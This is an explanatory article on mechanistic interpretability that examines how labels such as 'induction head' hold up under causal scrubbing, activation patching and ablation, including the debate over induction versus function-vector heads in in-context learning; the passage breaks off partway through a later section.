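# How Often Functional Labels for Neural Network Components Survive Later Scrutiny

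## What is a functional label, and what evidence supports one?

A functional label is a name or sentence that describes the job of a component in a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They study its components singly or in small groups and give some of them functional labels. For example, an "induction head" is supposed to continue repeated text, a "name mover" to copy the right person's name into the answer, and a "knowledge neuron" to store a fact.

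Functional labels let people reason about a network without considering billions of weights one by one. A description such as "these heads copy the name" can become part of a larger explanation, and then part of an argument about whether a model is safe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, treats every such description as a hypothesis until somebody has validated it. Researchers have since re-examined many of the best-known labels with sharper tests. Some labels held up, while others covered less than researchers had thought or described the wrong function. Judging whether a label has survived requires being clear about what it implies and which experiments could contradict it.

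### The components

Most of these labels belong to parts of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. All the layers pass information to one another through this stream, which does no processing of its own.

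Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns attention weights, which sum to one, to the current position and every earlier one. Its output at position i is the sum, over every position j up to and including i, of a(i,j) · x(j) · W, where a(i,j) is the attention weight, x(j) is the residual stream at j, and W is a matrix fixed in training. The head adds this output to the residual stream at i. Separate parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so two heads with identical attention patterns can write quite different things.

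Neurons work on one token position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector. The neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, then adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6. The final stream is the sum of everything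 the components added to it, so each logit is also a sum of their contributions, ignoring a normalisation step. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head directly added to the logit for "Paris".

However, what a network represents may not line up with single neurons, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one autoencoder for each of a model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. The reconstruction always leaves some error, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that rebuilding the activations well does not make a set of latents the only one that could. Even the choice of a latent as the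 unit to label is therefore partly a hypothesis.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, along with the connections between them, that researchers think produces one behaviour. Labels for single components often come from research on circuits, and some make sense only within a particular circuit.

### The claims inside a label

A functional label can include up to four claims about a component: when it is active, what it computes, what effect its output has, and over what range of inputs all this holds. Many labels include only some of these. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes descriptions of what makes a component activate from those of what happens afterwards, and treats descriptions that cover both as better. A reference note, *Attention Head Labels*, similarly distinguishes pattern labels, which record where a head attends, from mechanism labels, which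 also require evidence about what the head writes and what changes when someone intervenes on it.

The induction head illustrates this. Suppose a text has the form A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat", and the model should predict "sat" next. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends one step back at every position and copies the identity of that token into the current position, so the position of B also encodes that A came just before it. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. It attends to B, where the match is best, and copies B into the stream, which raises B's logit.

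That account contains a claim about computation (the head matches the current token against the token before each position) and one about effect (it raises the logit for B). The head should also be active only where the current token has occurred before. Elhage and colleagues found that where it has not, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. The rule should also hold for any A and B. They tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right place.

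Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned that test into a definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching") and must raise that token's logit ("copying"). They conceded that their earlier paper had been vague on this point. It had reported several behaviours that tended to occur together and named the heads that showed them.

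Olsson and colleagues then argued that heads meeting this narrow definition account for most in-context learning. The best-known form is few-shot learning, in which a user puts several worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one without any change to its weights. They mainly used a broader measure, the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Under either measure, the claim is about the size and range of the heads' effect, so it could be false even if the heads meet the definition. They rated their own evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for this broader claim in large models.

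A label's range can also shift because the term's meaning broadens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole multi-token words and support tasks such as word-level translation. Readers who see "induction head" in a later paper therefore have to check which kind the term refers to.

### The evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is observational. A researcher runs the model on many texts and records when a neuron or latent is active, or where a head attends. These records show when the component is active but provide little evidence about its effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review other researchers' experiments. In some, replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones left its predictions unchanged, and in others, removing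 the most-attended tokens often changed little. Attention patterns alone cannot show whether a head's effect is positive or negative, since a head that promotes a name and a head that suppresses it may both attend to that name.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a component's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrates this with sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training pairs all had both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still read tense from one such encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same encoder trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from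 the pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, probe accuracy was only about 60% for encoders that started from random vectors.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compared probes' accuracy on parts of speech with their accuracy on a control task that gave each word type a random label. A flexible probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its success on parts of speech is much better evidence about the network.

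Ablation is the first of the usual tests that interferes with the model. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measures the change in performance. If performance drops, the component was necessary for the behaviour on those prompts. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that ablating induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than performance without examples. Blocking only the heads' induction pattern did about as much harm as removing the heads. This comparison supports the label better than the performance drop alone, because it links the drop to the computation that the label names.

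If a network performs worse without a component, that doesn't show what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and they borrow a warning from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, because the sudden change upsets other circuits downstream, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Networks also have the reverse problem, self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one, so the damage understates its importance.

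Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation copied over from the clean run. The score is usually the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and the effect is

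patching effect = score in the patched run − score in the corrupted run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corrupted run gives Paris 11 and Rome 14, a score of −3, and the patched run gives Paris 13 and Rome 12, a score of +1. The patch raises the score by 4. If the clean run scored +5, full recovery would be a rise of 8, so the patch restored half. The result depends on the choice of score. If Paris and Rome were the only candidates, the probability of Paris would be about 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.73 in the patched run and 0.99 in the clean run, so the patch would appear to restore nearly three quarters of the lost probability.

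Patching is attractive because it lets researchers choose which difference between prompts to test. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt tests where it handles the language. But a patch between two prompts that both call for a city will miss any component that determines that the answer is a city.

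The direction of patching also affects which components a researcher identifies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two together. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests which components are sufficient to restore the answer. This identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests which components are necessary, and this identifies both the head and the neuron. A researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the head plays no role.

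All of this evidence applies only to the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits with refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, then refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If changing the layer's activations changes refusal, then the intervention works under the tested conditions, but this does not show that it has found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new jailbreaks. One test also cannot replace another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found an attention head that a model needed for a task. Restoring the head's clean activation repaired most of the damage from removing it, but the same activation did not carry the computation into a different prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore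 combines four criteria: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the discovery. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method related to patching, tests a whole hypothesis at once.

### Four outcomes for a label

When later work revisits a label, we judge the label in its original wording, including any hedges, and assign the case to one of four outcomes.

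| Outcome | Stated job, on the original kind of input | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | Holds | Holds wherever later work tested it |
| Narrowed | Holds | Holds only for some of the inputs, models or behaviours claimed |
| Relabelled | A different job explains the same behaviour better | Judged afresh for the new label |
| Overturned | Wrong, with no better job for the component to take its place | None left |

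Narrowed and relabelled are the hardest outcomes to tell apart. A label is narrowed if the old description still predicts what the component does on the inputs originally studied, even if the component does other things on other inputs. The component is relabelled if a new description correctly predicts results on the original inputs that the old one gets wrong. A label that nobody has retested has no outcome and should not be counted as surviving.

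A failed replication differs from a disputed explanation. In a failed replication, someone repeats the experiment on the same model with the same method and the effect does not appear. The label then loses that support, and it is overturned if no other evidence supports it. If the effect is missing only in another model, the result limits how widely the label applies. Often, though, the measurements replicate and researchers disagree about what they mean. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows how easily this can happen. In small trained networks, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour and a third found both partly correct. Such a conflict is not evidence that either team's measurements were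 wrong, and whether a label is narrowed or relabelled depends on which description better predicts the next experiment.

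## How does causal scrubbing test a label, and what did it find?

Ablating a component can show that a model depends on it, but a functional label also describes what information the component handles. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a way to test both. Redwood wanted to replace the ad hoc checks in earlier papers with one procedure that would work for most mechanistic explanations.

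A label implies that a component ignores certain differences between inputs, and causal scrubbing tests whether it does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If the label is right, a researcher can replace the component's activation on one even number with its activation on another, and the model's output shouldn't change. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps throughout the network in the same run and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

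### The algorithm

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the full write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, begins with two graphs. One represents the network's computation, divided into nodes such as attention heads. The other represents the hypothesis, and its nodes are features that a person can understand. A mapping links each node of the hypothesis to the network node that supposedly computes it. If the hypothesis is right, any unmapped network node is irrelevant to the behaviour.

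Their example is a small network that receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is above 3. Under the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results, and node C contributes nothing. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is yes. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D should depend only on the final answer, so the algorithm picks another input with the answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
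2. A should depend only on whether the first number is above 3. In (8, 0, 4) it is, so A can run on any input for which that is true, such as (9, 5, 1).
3. B should depend only on whether the second number is above 3. In (8, 0, 4) it isn't, so B can run on an input such as (7, 2, 2).
4. C should not matter, so it runs on a random input.

D then combines activations that come from three different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still yes. The algorithm also randomises whatever A and B should ignore, so A might get its first number from (9, 5, 1) and the other two from somewhere else. Repeating the procedure many times gives the scrubbed network's average loss (the error score that training reduces). The team converts this into a percentage:

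loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is the untouched model's loss. The baseline is usually the model's loss after the correct answers are shuffled, so that each output is scored against the answer to another input. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raised the loss to the baseline. Scores can fall outside this range.

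Suppose the small network is always right, the first two numbers are each above 3 half the time, independently, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The right answer is yes for three quarters of inputs, so shuffling the labels gives a baseline loss of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%. To test the false hypothesis that only A matters, causal scrubbing runs B on random inputs. When the first number is above 3, the network's answer is still correct. When it isn't, which is half the time, the answer depends on B's random input and is wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss is therefore 25%, and the loss recovered is (37.5 − 25) / 37.5, or 33%. The true hypothesis would recover 100%.

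Causal scrubbing always takes its replacement activations from real inputs. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, with unpredictable effects on the loss. It can also trigger self-repair, in which another component compensates for the missing one. Chan and colleagues imagine a model in which zeroing module M2 activates a backup, M3, so M2 seems irrelevant. Using an activation from another input instead keeps M2 active with the wrong information, and performance drops.

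Most tests of a circuit change only the components outside it. Causal scrubbing is stricter. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. A circuit could therefore contain all the right components and still fail because their labels are wrong.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The Redwood team applied the method to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no neurons. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They tested the heads on ordinary web text instead of repeated random tokens, and only on predictions that follow tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The team used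 this gap of 0.053 as the scale, so 0% here means the loss with the heads' information scrambled, not the loss with shuffled labels.

An induction head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. It matches the query from its current position against the key from each position, and copies the values from the positions that match. On the simple account of induction, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the output of the previous-token head, and the value only on the token being copied.

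The team scrubbed each of these separately and then all three together. The simple account recovered only 35% of the gap, leaving a loss of about 0.194. The team then loosened the hypothesis step by step.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
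| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Plus exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest improvement came from including the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token whatever the text, so they alter its representation in a predictable way before it reaches the induction heads. The new hypothesis included this average effect but still treated the way their attention varies with context as irrelevant.

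The next change let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. In "Dursley", which the model reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. First-layer heads read plain token representations, so attending to another copy has the same result as attending to the current token. The team therefore then modelled these three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and scrubbed the difference.

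The last addition dealt with the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The team sorted positions into typical and atypical, and swapped the head's attention only between positions of the same type. This raised the score from 86% to 89%. Redwood Research's summary of the experiment gives 86% because it leaves out this step. A looser hypothesis had reached 91%, but only by leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed, so it explained less.

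These results narrow the induction label but do not overturn it. The heads still find an earlier match and copy what followed, but on natural text they match on more than one token and receive information by more routes than the simple account includes. This may not have surprised the original researchers, since the Redwood team asked some of those behind the induction-heads paper to guess how much the simple account would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. The experiment covered only one very small model, so it does not show how the heads work in larger ones.

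### A network that checks parentheses

The team also studied a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings it was 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30.

A balanced string passes two checks. The count check is that it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the order check is that, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team already had labels for the main heads from earlier work. One first-layer head computes the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. Two later heads carry the result of the count check to the position where the model gives its answer, and another carries the result of the order check.

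The high-level claims did fairly well. A hypothesis that gave the later heads these jobs recovered 88% of the loss. It rose to 93% when the team added that the two count heads also respond to whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Claims about how the heads get their information did worse:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Later heads carry the count and order checks | 0.52 | 88% |
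| Count heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| Plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 to 0.55 | 88% |
| Or plus how the order head gets its information | 0.68 to 0.97 | 77% to 84% |
| Both of these details together | 1.22 | 72% |

Some decline is expected, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. The test of the final hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. The order head responds to a failure at any position, so a single misleading activation among about 40 can make the network answer "unbalanced". Still, if the hypothesis had been completely accurate, the swaps would have caused no decline.

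In a later comment, a team member gave the final result as both 80% and 72%. The formula gives (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), which is 72%.

The same comment revealed a bigger problem with the team's scale. The scale makes scores look high because shuffling the labels of a very confident model produces an enormous loss. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a "model" that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the final hypothesis. On the team's scale, this constant guess would recover about 87%, nearly as much as several of the hypotheses in the table.

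The commenter still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network is also very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and adjusting its confidence should make it much better than a constant guess. Its accuracy of 82% somewhat supports this, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. A reader replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without much more justification. The accuracy figures suggest that the final hypothesis captured something real, but the 72% figure alone doesn't show this.

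One of the team's controls also shows that a high score can be weak evidence for a particular label. In the hypothesis about the count heads' information, they replaced the first-layer head's output on that path with its output on a random string. The score fell only from 88% to 84%. The head's role on that path therefore accounted for four points, and most of the 88% depended on the rest of the hypothesis.

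### What a score means

Scrubbing can reject a hypothesis, but a high score does not prove one. Two features that usually occur together in the data allow nearly the same swaps, so it is hard to tell from scrubbing which one a component detects. For example, the first hypothesis about the parentheses left out the check on the opening parenthesis, and its score of 88% did not reveal the omission. A hypothesis can also score too well because it leaves out components that suppress the model's usual strategy. If those components only hurt performance on the test inputs, scrubbing them helps the model and makes up for errors elsewhere.

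*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a follow-up from March 2023, tested the method on small hand-built programs whose workings were known. The method worked in the first test, on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss was higher for hypotheses that were more wrong.

They then found false hypotheses that scored 100%. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always off by 2. Under the false hypothesis that the last entry doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that entry at random. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which cancels the mistake and gives an error of 0. In the other quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2,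 so the hypothesis recovers all the loss even though it is wrong about what the program computes.

Such cancellation is more likely when the original model performs badly, because swaps then have more room to improve its performance. The researchers recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs, and Redwood staff told them that Redwood had started doing this.

They also warned about vague hypotheses. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, who co-invented causal scrubbing, replied that it can tell sorting algorithms apart if the hypothesis spells out the intermediate steps. A label with little detail can pass easily because it rules out little.

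Readers suggested several repairs. One was to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's, which would expose the error in the addition example. One defence of the original measure was that some differences in output are just noise that an explanation of why a model performs well on average shouldn't have to reproduce. Shlegeris proposed choosing the allowed swaps that make a hypothesis look worst, instead of making as many as possible. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* says that a worst-case measure would avoid its counterexamples but might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

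Shlegeris also regretted describing scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now preferred to say that it derives one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with the model's behavior. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so passing proves little, though failing is more informative. Shlegeris rejected the complaint that scrubbing is too strict, because a correct hypothesis should survive the swaps it allows.

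Middling scores are harder to judge. A few months after publication, one author said their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages. They said of scores such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but one that scored far lower might be good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. For the labels in this section, an improvement over a simpler hypothesis on the same scale, such as the rise from 35% to 89% for induction, is therefore stronger evidence than any single percentage.

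### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers outside Redwood adopted the method. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) used it on a network that navigates mazes to find cheese, to test the hypothesis that 11 of its channels track the cheese's position. Swapping in those channels' activations from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but changed it significantly when the cheese was elsewhere. This comparison is easier to interpret than a percentage because the two kinds of swap differ in the property that the label names.

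Still, in a later review, Shlegeris wrote that few people had followed up on the work. He thought this was because scrubbing is a nuisance to implement, makes explanations look bad, and tests something the field cared too little about. The low scores had also helped persuade Redwood to stop its interpretability research a few months after publication. Shlegeris continued to think that scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. Another commenter objected that people had used scrubbing on many small models with decent success.

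Causal scrubbing remains well known, but the full procedure has proved hard to satisfy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to test a proposed structure. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand, but even these circuits fell short of scrubbing's standard. The paper instead used mean ablation, checked that removing the supposedly relevant parts destroyed performance, and left full scrubbing to future work.

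Researchers now often use simpler ablations instead of causal scrubbing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes three, which replace activations outside a circuit with activations from another example, with averages, or with learned constants. All three can test whether researchers have found the right components, but they don't test the labels on those components.

The other method in the November review, interchange intervention, does test labels. It uses activation patching to check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. It includes swaps that should change the answer, whereas scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the result intact. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes interchange intervention among the tests that AI agents can choose from when they check their own explanations of components.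 In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results of these swaps to separate the inputs that a hypothesis explains well from those it explains badly. This shows where a label fails, which a single average would hide.

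## Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Researchers used causal scrubbing to test how induction heads copy repeated text in a two-layer model. They did not test the broader claim by Olsson and colleagues that these heads are the main cause of in-context learning (learning from the prompt), and that claim needs different evidence.

### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues mainly measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over many texts. Loss is in nats (natural-log units), so a drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

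"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window early in training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't form induction heads, which need two layers, and they never gained much in-context learning.

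To go beyond this correlation, the team changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key one position earlier:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so induction needs only one layer. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Induction therefore seems to be enough to produce the jump, but a large model might also use other mechanisms.

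The most direct evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The team had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For these they relied mainly on timing, with only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, and on a few examples of heads that did more than copy. One head in the largest model attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

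Olsson and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that the window is when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They were also puzzled that the drop in loss was about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models are usually much better at few-shot tasks, so this measure may miss something that those tasks need.

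### A rival: function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning. Earlier researchers had found that the outputs of these heads contain a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding this representation, called a function vector, to a model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

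The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. It gave each head two scores.

The induction score is measured on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second copy, it measures how strongly the head attends to the token that followed that same token in the first copy. The result is averaged over 1,000 such sequences and normalised to between 0 and 1. The score tests the matching half of the 2022 definition but not the copying half.

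The function-vector score uses activation patching:

1. Average the head's output over normal few-shot prompts for a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts for that task, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" instead of "cold".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and record how much the correct answer gains.

function-vector score = correct answer's score with the replacement − its score without

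The researchers averaged this over many tasks, then classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads or function-vector heads, respectively. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. However, the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score.

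### Ablation with exclusion

This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. If a researcher removes the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction would be among them, and its loss could be what damages the model.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this through ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores first, skipping any in the top 2% for function vectors, and did the reverse for function-vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to compute the function-vector scores, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

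Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it seriously, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

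This suggests that earlier ablations credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that also scored highly for function vectors. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* did not separate the two roles. Its test of blocking only the induction pattern can't separate them either, because a head with both roles might use the same attention for each.

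The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. It's not surprising that heads chosen this way matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. But the result for induction heads doesn't depend on this advantage. Larger models could lose many of their strongest induction heads and still do few-shot tasks reasonably well, provided they kept a small set of other heads.

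### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations using the 2022 measure, which they renamed token-loss difference. The ranking reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

One reason is that ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. Olsson and colleagues examined individual predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book and found that most of the changes during the training window involved repeated tokens. The model became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times so far. Copying would produce both changes. But in many few-shot tasks, such as translation, the right answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't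 simply copy it.

The subtraction in the 2022 measure also matters. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated ablation with exclusion on three models of about 3 billion parameters and found the same split between the two measures. They also tracked the damage at each position in a text. The damage from removing function-vector heads appeared early in the text and then mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing.

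Token-loss difference compares the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th, so it detects heads that matter more later in a text, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both tokens. Both predictions get worse, but the difference between the losses stays the same. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, measured in-context learning falls by 0.2 nats.

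### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Induction heads might still help a model learn few-shot tasks during training, even if it later relies on other heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

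Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may keep performing induction while also taking on other functions, which would lower their induction scores. They considered this less likely because function-vector heads without high induction scores were also important for few-shot tasks.

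Two experiments that changed the training data or the training signal cast doubt on a simple link between copying and few-shot ability. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) masked selected positions during training to discourage copying. The resulting models were 66% less accurate than a normally trained model at repeating random sequences, and 89% less accurate with a variant of the method. They still learned abstractive tasks, which require more than copying from the prompt, and did so without the usual sudden change in loss. Some copying remained, so a weaker form of induction might still have helped with these tasks.

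Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach, mixing short repeated sequences into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads emerged in earlier layers, but few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function tasks, such as capitalising a word.

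### Writers and cancellers

Function-vector heads may not all do the same thing either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7", followed by a new pair to label. The rules came from two families, one based mostly on thresholds and one on divisibility, which gave six combinations of model and task.

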